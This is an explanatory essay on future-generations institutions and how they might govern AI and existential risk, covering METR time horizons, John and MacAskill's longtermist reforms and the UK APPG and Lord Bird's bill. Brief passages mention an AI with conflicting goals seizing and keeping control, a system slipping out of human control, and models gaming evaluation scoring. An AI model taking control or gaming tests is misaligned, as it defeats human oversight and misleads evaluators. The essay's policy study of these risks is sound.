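# Future-Generations Institutions and the Governance of AI and Existential Risk

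## What future-generations institutions are, and what extreme risks would demand of them

A future-generations institution is a public body or office whose stated job includes protecting the interests of people not yet born. Wales has a commissioner and Finland has a parliamentary committee. In the 2000s, Israel and Hungary each created an office with unusually strong powers. Most of these bodies grew out of environmental policy. Some researchers and politicians now want to use them, or new bodies like them, to guard against catastrophes that advanced technology, particularly artificial intelligence, might cause. Can offices designed to deal with environmental harm also protect future generations from AI?

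The case for such offices starts from the fact that politicians answer to people who vote every few years. People who will be born in 2080 have no vote and cannot be asked what they want. Many governments have accepted this point, at least on paper. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a study by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues for the democracy-support organisation International IDEA, reports that fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, and that more than half of all constitutions did by 2021.

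The sustainable development principle usually defines what the offices protect. It calls for meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The UN's Brundtland Commission popularised it in 1987, Israel's commissioner adopted it, and Welsh law builds on it. The principle suits water supplies and pension funds, which one generation can run down, leaving less for the next. It is less clear whether it covers a disaster that leaves no next generation, because people who never exist have no needs to meet.

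### Four kinds of institution

The existing bodies sort fairly well by what they do.

- An independent guardian or commissioner is an official outside the government of the day who reviews laws or policies on behalf of people not yet born, as in Wales.
- A parliamentary committee for the future consists of sitting legislators who study long-term questions, as in Finland.
- A foresight unit is a team of officials who practise foresight, the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions, by methods such as scenarios and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change).
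- A duty to assess long-term effects is a rule that obliges ministers or agencies to work out what their plans would do to people decades away.

One law can combine several of these, as the Welsh Act does by pairing its commissioner with a duty on public bodies. Governments have mostly kept to the more modest designs, but theorists have proposed much more radical ones. The philosopher Tyler John's *Institutions for Future Generations* (2019) lists 33 designs, including a court that would judge whether present society is endangering its descendants and an extra vote that citizens would cast for people not yet born.

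Governments have also kept these institutions weak. Averchenkova and colleagues found that most stand-alone bodies rely on advocacy, reporting and convening, and have little binding authority. The two strongest exceptions did not last. Israel left its commissioner's post vacant after 2006 and abolished it in 2010, and Hungary's parliament stripped its ombudsman of independence in a 2011 reform (Rose and Hoffmann, *Democratic Governance for the Future*, 2026).

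### What counts as an extreme risk

The British policy report *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) uses "extreme risk" to mean a high-impact threat of global reach. The term covers two narrower categories of risk.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life worldwide. Ord and colleagues give 10% or more of humanity as a rough scale, or about 800 million people today. The threshold is not settled, and Avin, Sundaram and colleagues note in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, that some work sets it at ten million deaths. Suppose, for example, that a nuclear-armed state lets an AI system interpret its early-warning data, the system reports an attack that is not happening, and the resulting nuclear exchange kills a tenth of humanity, though the survivors could still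 rebuild. Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to keep AI out of nuclear command and control for this sort of reason.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Humanity could not meaningfully recover from such an event, so by definition there is no precedent to learn from. The usual AI example is a system with at least human-level ability whose goals conflict with ours, and which takes control and keeps it. Some people might survive that, but *Extinction of the human species* (2025) explains that the category includes irrecoverable collapse and certain lasting dystopias as well as extinction.

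The umbrella term is useful when nobody can tell in advance which of the two categories a danger belongs to. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen more lethal than any natural one, the outbreak might kill a tenth of humanity or end civilisation for good, and a government would want to prevent it in either case.

Much of the interest in joining these risks to future-generations institutions comes from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. On that view, an existential catastrophe would be uniquely bad. Ord wrote in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, another submission to the Lords, that one such disaster would destroy the country's present and its whole future. The older institutions never needed longtermism to justify their work. Israel's commissioner counted a baby born tomorrow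 as a future generation, and he ended up speaking for living children too.

### How AI differs from climate change

Climate policy has an agreed unit, the degree of warming. Governments set a goal of keeping warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and an official with no scientific training can see that they are missing it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no comparable scale exists for AI. Unlike a degree, a point on an AI benchmark does not measure a fixed amount, so one more point may represent a large gain in ability or hardly any.

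The closest thing to a common yardstick is the "time horizon", which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Researchers estimate how long skilled people take to finish each task in a large set, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours or do any two-hour office task.

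In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

People still disagree about how far to trust that number. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, makes a statistical version of Lewis's complaint. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps.

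The harshest critic is the writer Ramez Naam, whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's work with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. At METR's pace, that gap is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing more slowly than the extrapolations, so the true lag may be longer. But even if the doubling time were twice as long as METR's, the horizon would triple every year, and few public bodies revise anything that often.

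Evidence about AI risk is also harder for a public institution to get than evidence about climate change. Every economy emits greenhouse gases, and scientists in any country can measure them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, comes from a handful of mostly private companies, and outsiders see only what those companies let them see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of even unusually generous access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let METR study internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions existed. A public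 guardian with less access than METR would have to guess at the risks.

The small number of frontier AI developers also has an upside. A regulator has to change the behaviour of only a few companies, rather than the millions of firms and households that would have to change to cut emissions. But most public bodies have no authority over any of these developers.

Most climate harm accumulates, so a commissioner who loses an argument about a coal plant this year can come back with better evidence next year. Climate change can also do irreversible damage, and Avin and colleagues count its extreme forms among the possible global catastrophes. They point out that any response to an existential risk has to come before the loss is irreversible. An office that learns by investigating complaints after the event is badly suited to these risks.

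The UK Government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* classes AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as "chronic" risks, which gradually erode parts of the economy, society or national security. Some AI harms will probably be gradual, but if a system slipped out of human control over a few weeks, a body that had treated AI as a chronic risk would have been watching for the wrong signs.

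### The five tests

These differences suggest five questions to ask about any body proposed as a guard against extreme risk, covering its mandate, expertise, powers, speed and durability. Many of the examples come from the Israeli and Hungarian offices because they offer the most to test against these questions.

The test for mandate is whether an institution's legal remit covers technological catastrophe or only the environment. Israel's commission more or less passes. Its statutory list of subjects, reproduced by the World Future Council (2016), included science and technology alongside natural resources and health, and a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, could add others. The remit did not cover foreign and security policy, so military AI might have been off limits. Hungary's ombudsman fails the test. The campaigners behind the office wanted a broad remit over justice between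 generations, but its supporters in parliament narrowed it to the environment to win the qualified majority they needed.

Expertise here means that staff can judge technical evidence for themselves. Hungary's office was well staffed for a future-generations institution, with 35 people compared with at most four in Israel. Rose and Hoffmann describe most of them as lawyers, working alongside two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a climate specialist and a physician. That team was suited to cases such as a noisy factory or a polluted river, but it could not have evaluated a frontier AI model. METR has the necessary expertise, although it is not a public body. Its staff test models on more than a hundred tasks and read suspicious runs by hand to catch cases where the model gamed the scoring.

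A guardian also needs the power to obtain information, the power to make others act, and jurisdiction over the people who create the risk. The Hungarian ombudsman of 2008 to 2011 had all three within environmental policy. He could demand confidential information from businesses, enter sites where irreversible damage was imminent, and suspend harmful administrative measures until a review of their legality. The Welsh commissioner's recommendations go to public bodies, which may decline them if they give reasons, and AI developers have no duty to respond. Even the Hungarian office would have lacked the jurisdiction it needed for AI, because a right to enter premises in Budapest would not let it inspect a model in a Californian company's data centre.

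Speed means acting before the important decision is made. Israel's commissioner saw draft bills and could decide how long he needed to assess them, which amounted to a power to delay. He once helped a law on schooling for disabled children pass quickly by hinting that he might use this power. That is clearly fast enough for legislation, but a company can release an AI model without any bill for a commissioner to delay. A body that depends on an annual report is too slow. If METR's trend held, the models described in one report would have a tenth of the time horizon of those on sale when the next came out. Passing a new law takes even longer. Wales took three years to get from a white paper to its Act, and on the same trend time horizons would double ten times in that period, a thousandfold increase.

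The strong offices were the least durable, meaning the least able to outlive the politicians who set them up. The Knesset could change the law behind the Israeli commission by simple majority. Its members came to resent the commission's cost and what they saw as its excessive authority to interfere in their work, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017). Hungary's ombudsman was better protected on paper, since only a two-thirds vote could remove the holder, but Viktor Orbán's coalition won two-thirds of the seats in 2010. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2024), a human rights group, dates the loss of autonomy to 1 January 2012, when the ombudsman became subordinate to a general commissioner for fundamental rights. The post survives in that form, and parliament still fills it by a two-thirds vote, according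 to the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *The Role of the Ombudsman*. Its future is uncertain again because Hungary's new government plans to replace the whole constitution, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). The Welsh office, which has milder powers, has been running since 2016 and is on its second commissioner.

So the tests conflict with each other. Israel's commissioner rarely used his power of delay, because using it antagonized the people who could abolish his office. Hungary's reformers got strong powers by accepting a narrow remit. An office that could delay a frontier AI model would face the same pressures, as well as pressure from some of the world's richest companies.

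### Two routes

People who want such institutions to deal with AI have taken one of two routes. Some try to widen the remit of an existing body, either by amending its statute or by persuading the office-holder to take up the subject. They inherit a budget, a legal footing and some record of survival, but also staff and powers intended for other work. Others propose a new body and justify it by the interests of future people. They can write the mandate and choose the experts to suit the danger, but they have to win political support from scratch and explain why the argument should involve future people at all, when a catastrophe of this size would also kill many current voters.

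## John and MacAskill's proposals for longtermist institutions

The philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill designed new bodies from scratch. Their paper *Longtermist Institutional Reform* began as a working paper in 2020 and became a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection from an advisory group for large donors. The paper proposes three modest reforms that a government could start now and one radical reform that might take generations.

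### The argument

The case rests on four premises.

1. People who will live later matter as much as people alive today.
2. They will probably outnumber us by thousands or millions to one.
3. Governments neglect them, for causes that political scientists can identify.
4. New institutions can weaken those causes.

John and MacAskill conclude that bringing governments' incentives into line with the interests of future generations should be a moral priority.

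Under the first premise, a harm does not count for less merely because it happens later. If harms were discounted by 3% a year, one death today would outweigh 19 deaths a century from now. Economists discount future income, partly because later people will probably be richer. But according to Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* (2022), most philosophers refuse to discount well-being itself.

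The second premise is an estimate of how many people will live in the future. If humans last as long as a typical mammal species, we have about 700,000 years left. Barrett and Schmidt give a fairly cautious figure of 10<sup>14</sup> future people, or roughly 10,000 for each person alive today.

These two premises support the argument more strongly for a catastrophe that leaves survivors and descendants than for extinction, the case longtermists care about most. Some philosophers hold that bringing a new person into existence is neither good nor bad. On that view, a government that let an AI system kill everyone would wrong the eight billion people who died, but not the trillions who were never born. Barrett and Schmidt find the same difficulty in theories of justice between generations.

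The fourth premise relies on the size of the state. Governments together spend more than $25 trillion a year, and their laws also shape what people think is acceptable. Barrett and Schmidt add that governments escape a common objection to longtermism. By expected-value reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives is better than saving a hundred people for certain, which strikes many people as fanatical. A private donor to AI safety may face such odds, but a government has a much better chance of making a difference. Barrett and Schmidt admit that the objection may still apply to individuals who try to reform the government.

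### Why governments neglect the future

The argument depends most on the third premise, because each reform is meant to address a particular cause. John and MacAskill sort these causes into three groups.

Epistemic causes are gaps and errors in politicians' knowledge. Some caution is rational, since nobody can be sure that a policy will still be working in 50 years. But some errors come from relying on the recent past. When the new coronavirus appeared, officials may have assumed that it would behave like SARS and MERS instead of forecasting from its own rate of spread.

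Motivational causes affect even well-informed people. Politicians are impatient, they favour people they know, and they put off problems that they cannot see.

Institutional causes of short-termism affect even well-informed, well-meaning politicians. Elections reward politicians for benefits that voters notice before the next vote, and budget rules often leave out effects more than a few years away. Governments also cannot bind their successors, so voters have reason to doubt that a sacrifice made now will ever bring the promised benefits.

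In a later chapter, *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John cites evidence that suggests impatience matters less than the other causes. In an experiment, Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 American adults about a pension reform that would raise taxes and cut benefits for either 5 or 40 years to avoid much larger taxes and cuts afterwards. Impatience explained little of the opposition. People mainly doubted that the policy would work and that later politicians would keep the bargain. Age made no discernible difference, which undermines the popular idea of helping future generations by giving young people more votes.

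The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in his *evaluation of longtermist institutional reform* that trusting past experience over abstract forecasts is a reasonable political philosophy, and that John and MacAskill mislabel it as a bias. He has a point about problems that societies have solved before, but past experience is a poor guide to existential risk, which has no precedent.

### Research institutions and archivists

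To see how the four reforms would work, suppose a country requires a licence for any AI model above a certain level of ability. A company applies to release a model that can run a research laboratory largely unaided. The model might speed up medical research, but outside testers see a small chance that people could lose control of it. The minister has 90 days to decide.

The first reform would create research institutes inside government but independent of its ministries. Professional associations, rather than politicians, might choose the researchers. The institutes would set their own agenda and publish regular reports that track long-term trends, summarise research for legislators, estimate the effects of policies and raise problems that elections crowd out. A stronger version could oblige the legislature to read and answer the reports. John's later paper *Securing Political Accountability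 to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* gives archivists a clearer job. They would record decisions and the deliberations behind them, so that later officials could learn from them and judge them.

The main precedent is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. Congress closed it even though 91% of congressional staff in a 1990 survey had rated its reports as useful or very useful.

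Patel objects that experts can be confidently wrong. In the 1970s many of them expected oil production to peak by the 1990s, and he thinks a longtermist institute would have told the government to stockpile foreign oil, making heating and transport unaffordable for the poorest. One analysis, however, credits the Office of Technology Assessment's 1980s studies of synthetic fuels, a substitute for oil, with helping to save about $60 billion. This is a single favourable case, but it suggests that a competent institute can also restrain a panic.

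In the licensing case, an institute would be most useful before the company applied. A standing AI team could tell the minister which tests to demand and how earlier models had behaved. A team that started on the day of the application would struggle to finish within 90 days. The institute's right to publish reports also would not require the company to hand over its model. Apart from their reputation, the researchers would gain nothing under this design from being right.

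### Futures assemblies

A futures assembly is a permanent citizens' assembly with a mandate to represent future generations. A lottery would pick 50 to 250 citizens, who would serve full-time for about two years on roughly a legislator's salary. They could choose their own topics and call in experts. Their advice would not bind the government, but John and MacAskill expect that the government would find it embarrassing to ignore a representative sample of the public. Members would never face an election or raise campaign money, which would remove two of the strongest institutional causes of short-termism.

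The best-known precedent is Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, set up in 2016, which prompted the referendum that ended the constitutional ban on abortion and also shaped the national climate plan. It shows that a randomly chosen body can influence an elected one, but there is much less evidence that its members would act for people born in 2150. John cites research from Kochi University in Japan, which found that parents who cast a vote for their children chose a different party from their usual one in a sizable minority of cases. Those parents were voting for children they knew and loved, so the finding may not extend to strangers in the distant future.

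The assembly could not study the company's application properly in 90 days. A full term, meanwhile, is long by the standards of AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in two years, and the models members had learned about would be out of use by the time they left office. An assembly would do better with questions that change slowly, such as how much risk of catastrophe the public will accept in exchange for new medicines. A minister could apply its answer to many licences.

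### Posterity impact assessments

Many countries make developers assess the environmental damage a project might do. John and MacAskill would require a similar assessment of how laws affect later generations. Legislators who proposed a law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years would have to publish one. The assessment would have no end date and would give a harm in 200 years the same weight as a harm next year. The rule might apply to every bill, or only when a court or a minority of legislators asked for an assessment. Lord Bird's bill in the British parliament, which John and MacAskill take as a precedent, would have made public bodies look at least 25 years ahead.

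A bill's sponsors could face a soft or hard penalty for an unfavorable assessment. The soft penalty is the embarrassment of sponsoring a harmful bill. The hard penalty is an insurance premium equal to the expected damage, perhaps with a deduction for expected benefits. Of the three modest reforms, only this one could put a price on a risky decision when politicians make it.

The company's licence would probably escape assessment, because a minister who grants a licence is not proposing a law. The assessment would have applied earlier, when parliament debated the licensing system. Suppose the government extended the hard version to licences, and its assessors put the chance of a disaster that kills 800 million people at 1 in 10,000. At $1 million a life, the premium would be $80 billion, and the minister would surely refuse. If the assessors put the chance at 1 in a million, the premium would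 fall to $800 million, which the country might willingly pay for a few new drugs. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between those two probabilities. For extinction, the premium would also differ from ordinary insurance, since nobody would be left to claim on it.

### A legislative house for future generations

The radical reform is an upper house of parliament that would work only for future generations, while the lower house looked after people alive today. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. A constitution would protect the basic rights of present and future people against both houses.

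A lottery would again choose the members, with some seats for experts drawn at random from different fields. The house would work with an independent research institute to set measurable long-term targets and update them as predictions failed. Members would have to cite a target whenever they justified a vote.

Members would also receive "backwards pensions", which the state would set several decades after they left office, according to how things had turned out. The state could check whether the country had met the house's targets, or let the future-generations house of that day decide. In the second version, the judges would know that a later house would judge them too. Members would have to be young enough on joining to have a good chance of living to collect the pension.

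The house for future generations is the only one of the four reforms that could block the government. It could reject any law that let a minister license an AI model without proof that its operators could shut it down. But it would have no say over individual licences unless the law gave it one. The targets set for its members would matter as much as its powers, because members whose pensions were linked to economic growth might push the minister to approve licences.

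John and MacAskill call the idea speculative and think in terms of decades and centuries. They cite the fate of the Israeli and Hungarian offices as evidence that strong bodies cannot yet survive a change of government. The reform powerful enough for the licensing case is therefore the least likely to exist when the company applies.

Barrett and Schmidt distinguish targeted reforms, which address a specific danger such as engineered pandemics, from broad ones, which try to improve long-term decisions in general. They also distinguish urgent reforms, which pursue what is achievable now, from patient ones, which work towards something better over time. John and MacAskill's reforms are all broad, and the upper house is also patient. Targeted reform makes more sense when people know what they want to prevent, and urgent reform makes more sense if the present generation has unusual control over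 the long-run future. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years has both reasons to start with a body that can test models.

### Riedel's public-choice criticism

In July 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel criticised the paper using public choice, the branch of economics that assumes people in politics pursue their own interests much as they do in markets. Riedel asked how the research institutes would keep out interest groups, and why citizens in an assembly would serve future people just because their mandate told them to. Riedel also questioned the impact assessments. Opponents of building projects already use environmental assessments to cause delay, even though those forecasts can often be checked within a reasonable time, unlike a forecast about the year 2200.

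The licensing case shows how this could go wrong. A rival company could demand a longer assessment to delay the applicant, while the applicant could pay for a study showing that every month of delay would cause deaths. Both would claim to speak for future generations, who cannot dispute what is said on their behalf.

John's best reply was that interest groups already influence universities, private think tanks and elected politicians, so a new body only needs to resist them better than those do. Frequent turnover would help, as would choosing researchers by lot or through professional associations. Most people already care somewhat about the future, so an assembly only has to free its members from the elections, fundraising and party loyalty that keep them from acting on that concern.

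I think this reply succeeds for the assembly but is weaker for the institutes. Professions have blind spots, and Ilan and Shakked Noy devote a chapter, *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, to those of academic economists. AI poses a further problem because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

John conceded that the question about assessments was the hardest and suggested that an independent body could write them. Patel would instead give enforcement to a single agency, so that the government could fire its head for unreasonable decisions. That would make the head answerable, but only to the politicians whose short-termism the assessments are meant to correct.

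A contributor to the online discussion *representing future generations in the political process* is more hopeful, and argues that new institutions signal that decent people care about the future, which changes attitudes and makes the next reform easier. That may happen with mild reforms, but strong ones produced a backlash in Israel and Hungary.

### Retrospective accountability

In a later chapter in Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), John tries to supply the incentive that Riedel found missing. He moves the backwards pension from the imagined upper house to a futures assembly with mostly advisory powers.

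This assembly would have 100 to 600 members, chosen by lottery for a single term of three to five years. They would spend about the first year learning the job, partly by judging the assembly that sat 30 years before and setting its members' bonuses. Thirty years later, another assembly would judge them. In his chapter on youth, John prefers members under 40, who can wait longer for a reward and still enjoy it.

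A single audit makes members look 30 years ahead, and a chain of audits should make them look further. Members in 2030 want to please the auditors of 2060, who want to please the auditors of 2090, so the members of 2030 have a reason to care about 2090 too.

The chain can fail if auditors hand out bonuses that nobody has earned. Giving away public money costs them nothing, and they may enjoy being generous. The economist Charlotte Siegmann worked out when they would resist the temptation, in an appendix to John's paper on retrospective accountability. The condition is

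γ < 1 − δ

Here γ is the value auditors get from giving a predecessor one dollar, and δ is the discount they apply to a dollar they might receive in 30 years, which covers impatience, the chance of dying first and the chance that someone abolishes the scheme. An auditor who pays an undeserved bonus risks losing the reward for honest judging, so the future reward has to be worth more than the pleasure of generosity. If the condition fails, each generation needs a larger reward than the last, and the cost grows without limit.

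Suppose the scheme has a 60% chance of lasting 30 years, a member has a 90% chance of living that long, and members value money received in 30 years half as much as money received now. Then 1 − δ is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.27. The scheme works if an auditor values giving a stranger $100 at less than $27, as most people do.

Siegmann's condition makes honest judging possible but does not guarantee it, because a corrupt line of assemblies could keep rewarding one another for doing nothing. John expects members to follow the official purpose of their office and voters to abolish an assembly that openly ignored it. He also wants the law to appoint replacement auditors if a government abolishes the assembly, so that members can still trust the promise of payment. Members would need a lot of trust, since they would be paid 30 years later and Israel's commissioner was in office for only about five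 years.

### Existential risk and the missing judges

The scheme gives members some incentive to prevent a catastrophe that leaves a working state. If a pathogen designed with an AI model killed a tenth of humanity, later auditors could withhold the bonuses of an assembly that had recommended releasing the model. No auditors would remain after extinction, and the more likely members think an existential catastrophe is, the less a future bonus is worth to them. If members in the example above also saw a one-in-five chance that such a catastrophe would end the scheme, they would value a future dollar at about 22 cents instead of 27.

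The bonus could even reward recklessness. Suppose that advising against the company's licence would earn each member $100,000 in 30 years. Advising in favour would earn $110,000 if humanity survived, because the country would be richer, but it would carry a 5% chance of extinction. The expected bonus for recommending the licence is 95% of $110,000, or $104,500, so a member who cared only about the bonus would recommend it despite the risk. Real members would also care about their own lives, and that might be enough to stop them without any appeal to longtermism.

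Part of the problem is judging by results. Auditors can judge a gamble with human survival only if humanity survived it, so the gamble will always look better to them than it was. John considers judging an assembly by the information it had at the time instead, and finds neither method clearly better in general. For existential risk, I think judging by the information available is clearly better, because it lets the auditors of 2060 punish an assembly that took a 5% risk and got lucky. They would need good archives and would have to be willing to penalise people whose gamble had made their own generation richer.

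Assemblies could also score themselves on nearer-term goals. John's examples include an international treaty on beneficial AI and a target level of existential risk in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It is easy to check whether a treaty exists, but the market price is a less reliable measure because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Traders therefore have little reason to push the price up to the true risk.

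A lasting dystopia creates a different problem. If a government used AI to make its power permanent, people could still serve as auditors, but the government would choose them. They might reward the assembly that had let it take permanent control.

John accepts that his scheme might lead politicians to look a hundred to a thousand years ahead, but very probably not a million. He leaves it to future work to find narrower incentives for preventing catastrophes that would permanently end civilisation.

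## The UK parliamentary group for future generations and Lord Bird's bill

Cambridge students started a small group in the British parliament that wanted politicians to take existential risk as seriously as pensions or housing. The group helped with Lord Bird's bill, which was its best chance of putting that concern into law. John and MacAskill cite the bill as a precedent for their impact assessments.

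### How the group began

Three members of Cambridge's Future of Sentience Society compared how other countries represent people not yet born. Their paper, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan's *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (2018), recommends that Britain start with an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) and work up to a select committee, a formal committee of legislators that examines government policy. In the meantime, it proposes that Parliament require ministers to describe the long-term risks of every government bill in its explanatory notes, and that research institutes form an expert panel to influence policy.

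The students and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) set up the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017, a few months before the paper's formal publication. Daniel Zeichner MP became its first chair, and the astronomer Lord Rees, who co-founded CSER, became an officer. According to CSER, the founders chose an APPG because it offered direct access to political decisions and independence from the government.

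An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is a group of MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) who meet to discuss a shared interest. Parliament recognises APPGs but gives them no formal powers or money, so charities or companies often pay for their staff. An APPG can hold events, brief its members and run inquiries, but it cannot compel a minister or an AI company to answer questions. Select committees, by contrast, can call the government to give evidence. Sam Hilton, who later ran the secretariat of the APPG for Future Generations, estimates in a chapter of Cargill and John's collection that about 40% of select committee recommendations take effect.

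### The group's work on AI

At the group's first meeting, Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, told members that technologies like AI are hard to regulate because their potential may stay unknown for years, even though people are well placed to influence them early on.

In July 2018 the group held an event in the House of Commons called "How do We Make AI Safe for Humans?", with Rees in the chair. According to CSER's account, the four speakers disagreed about what the danger was. Edward Felten, a technology adviser in Barack Obama's White House, expected steady progress in narrow systems, each good at one kind of task, with no sudden leap in intelligence. He thought people were more likely to lose control by building systems too complex to understand than because machines seized it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worried mainly about inequality, because AI makes individual skills less valuable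 and workers easier to replace.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought there was a real chance of general AI within a few decades. He wanted politicians to prepare for three problems: keeping such systems under human control, preventing an international race to build them, and working out whether digital minds deserve moral concern. Felten's forecast is the most outdated, because the leading models are now general-purpose, but his worry about complexity applies to them too.

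Shahar Avin of CSER listed four things a government could try to govern: algorithms, hardware, data and skilled people. He thought rules on algorithms were very unlikely to work, because ideas spread. Hardware looked easier to govern, since a few countries hold most of the computing power, but governments would first have to find out what people were using it for.

An event like this could teach legislators what to ask, but the group could not act on the answers. It did little work on AI afterwards. Hilton's chapter mentions "shallow dives" into AI and autonomous weapons in 2019 and 2020, along with help for civil servants working on AI policy. The secretariat's breakdown of its time for the following year does not list AI separately. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a charity evaluator's recommendation to donors from before the 2024 general election,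 listed research on large language models, the security of AI systems and autonomous weapons among the things the group would like to do with more money.

### The price of a policy win

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over as its secretariat. Over the next 13 months, the group cost £38,000 to run, and its membership rose from 23 parliamentarians to 75. Over the 13 months from June 2020, it cost £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff, and membership reached 108.

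Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, claim roughly one key policy win per £35,000, based on dividing the cost of both periods, £101,500, by three achievements. The first was a House of Lords committee on risk planning. The second was the Scottish National Party's promise, made while it governed Scotland, of a law to protect future generations. The third was the British government's promise in March 2021 to review how it assesses national risks.

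For each of the two later wins, Brian and Hilton estimated the group's share of the credit and the chance that the change would not have happened without the group. They put both figures at 95% for the Scottish promise. After one of the group's events, the secretariat learned that Philippa Whitford, an SNP MP, was interested in the idea, and helped her draft a resolution. Her party's conference passed it, and most of its content went into the party's manifesto.

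Brian and Hilton scored the risk review at 85% for the group's credit and 67% for the chance that it would not have happened without the group. The secretariat had published a paper on British risk management, officials had emailed to say that a review was coming, and the deputy national security adviser had written to thank Hilton. Before writing the paper, Brian and Hilton would have put the chance of a review happening anyway at under 10%. They raised it to about a third because success had come so easily that they thought the government might already have been planning one.

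That adjustment is sensible and makes little difference to the cost per win. If the two wins count as 0.95 and 0.67 of a win, the second period produced 1.62 wins at about £39,000 each. But these are the secretariat's estimates of its own work, and it wrote the report partly to show funders what their grants had achieved. There was little outside evidence. Everyone who answered a feedback survey said the group had helped their work, but judging by the percentages, only about 11 people replied.

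A bigger problem is that both later wins were promises. A party can drop a manifesto pledge, and a government can review its methods without changing them.

### What became of the wins

In a follow-up review that runs to December 2025, Sam Hilton found that Scotland still had no commissioner, and he thought new legislation somewhat unlikely. He also found that Britain had improved how it identifies and manages extreme risks, but only incrementally. He cautioned that much of this work is not public.

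If the Scottish promise no longer counts, the cost rises to about £51,000 per win. That would still be very cheap if better risk assessment makes a catastrophe even slightly less likely, but nobody has measured whether it does. Hilton also found that other organisations had done much of the follow-up needed to turn promises into policy, so the group deserves a smaller share of the credit than the 2021 percentages gave it.

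The group was fragile. Hilton cut back to about a day a week in early 2021 because he could not raise enough money, and Natasha Brian, the junior member of staff, resigned in March 2022. Baylon then became the main member of staff. Her background was in defence and foresight, so the group turned towards scenario planning and Ukraine. It counts a cross-party foresight union in the Ukrainian parliament among its achievements. Hilton suspects some funders were by then paying for work that did not closely match their interests.

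In early 2024 a family emergency forced Baylon to stop work, and there was no money to hire a temporary replacement. The group lost its registration that March, so it missed the 2024 general election, when it had hoped party manifestos would include the recommendations of its inquiry into long-term policymaking. The inquiry had heard from former ministers, a Nobel laureate and former heads of the civil service, but the secretariat never published it. The group registered again and resumed events in November 2025, with new officers and Baylon's support. Hilton has left the group.

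Israel's commission and Hungary's ombudsman lost their positions because their powers annoyed politicians. The APPG, which had no such powers, disappeared for 20 months because one person could not work.

### Lord Bird's bill

John Bird founded *The Big Issue*, a magazine that homeless people sell, and entered the House of Lords to prevent poverty. He became the group's co-chair and led the campaign for a law on future generations. His reasons had little to do with extinction. In the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2021), he suggested that such a law might have made earlier governments hesitate before closing mental hospitals or charging students for university. He also said that he had "nicked" the bill from Wales.

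The 2021 text, UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]*, would have applied the sustainable development principle to public bodies across the United Kingdom, apart from functions that belong to the devolved governments. It would have worked in stages:

1. A public consultation would recommend national wellbeing goals, and a minister would set them by regulation.
2. Each public body would choose objectives that contributed to those goals, and would have a duty to meet them.
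3. A body that wanted to change spending, taxes or policy would publish an assessment of the effects on future generations, looking at least 25 years ahead, or explain why it did not need one.
4. A Future Generations Commission would review public bodies and recommend improvements. They would have to follow its recommendations or publish their reasons for refusing.
5. If a body failed in these duties, the Commission could investigate and ask a court for an order. Members of the public could also sue, and courts could impose fines.

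The prime minister would appoint the commissioners to seven-year terms, but only after parliamentary hearings and a vote in each house. A joint committee of six MPs and six peers could examine any bill from a long-term perspective, propose amendments and hold its own inquiries.

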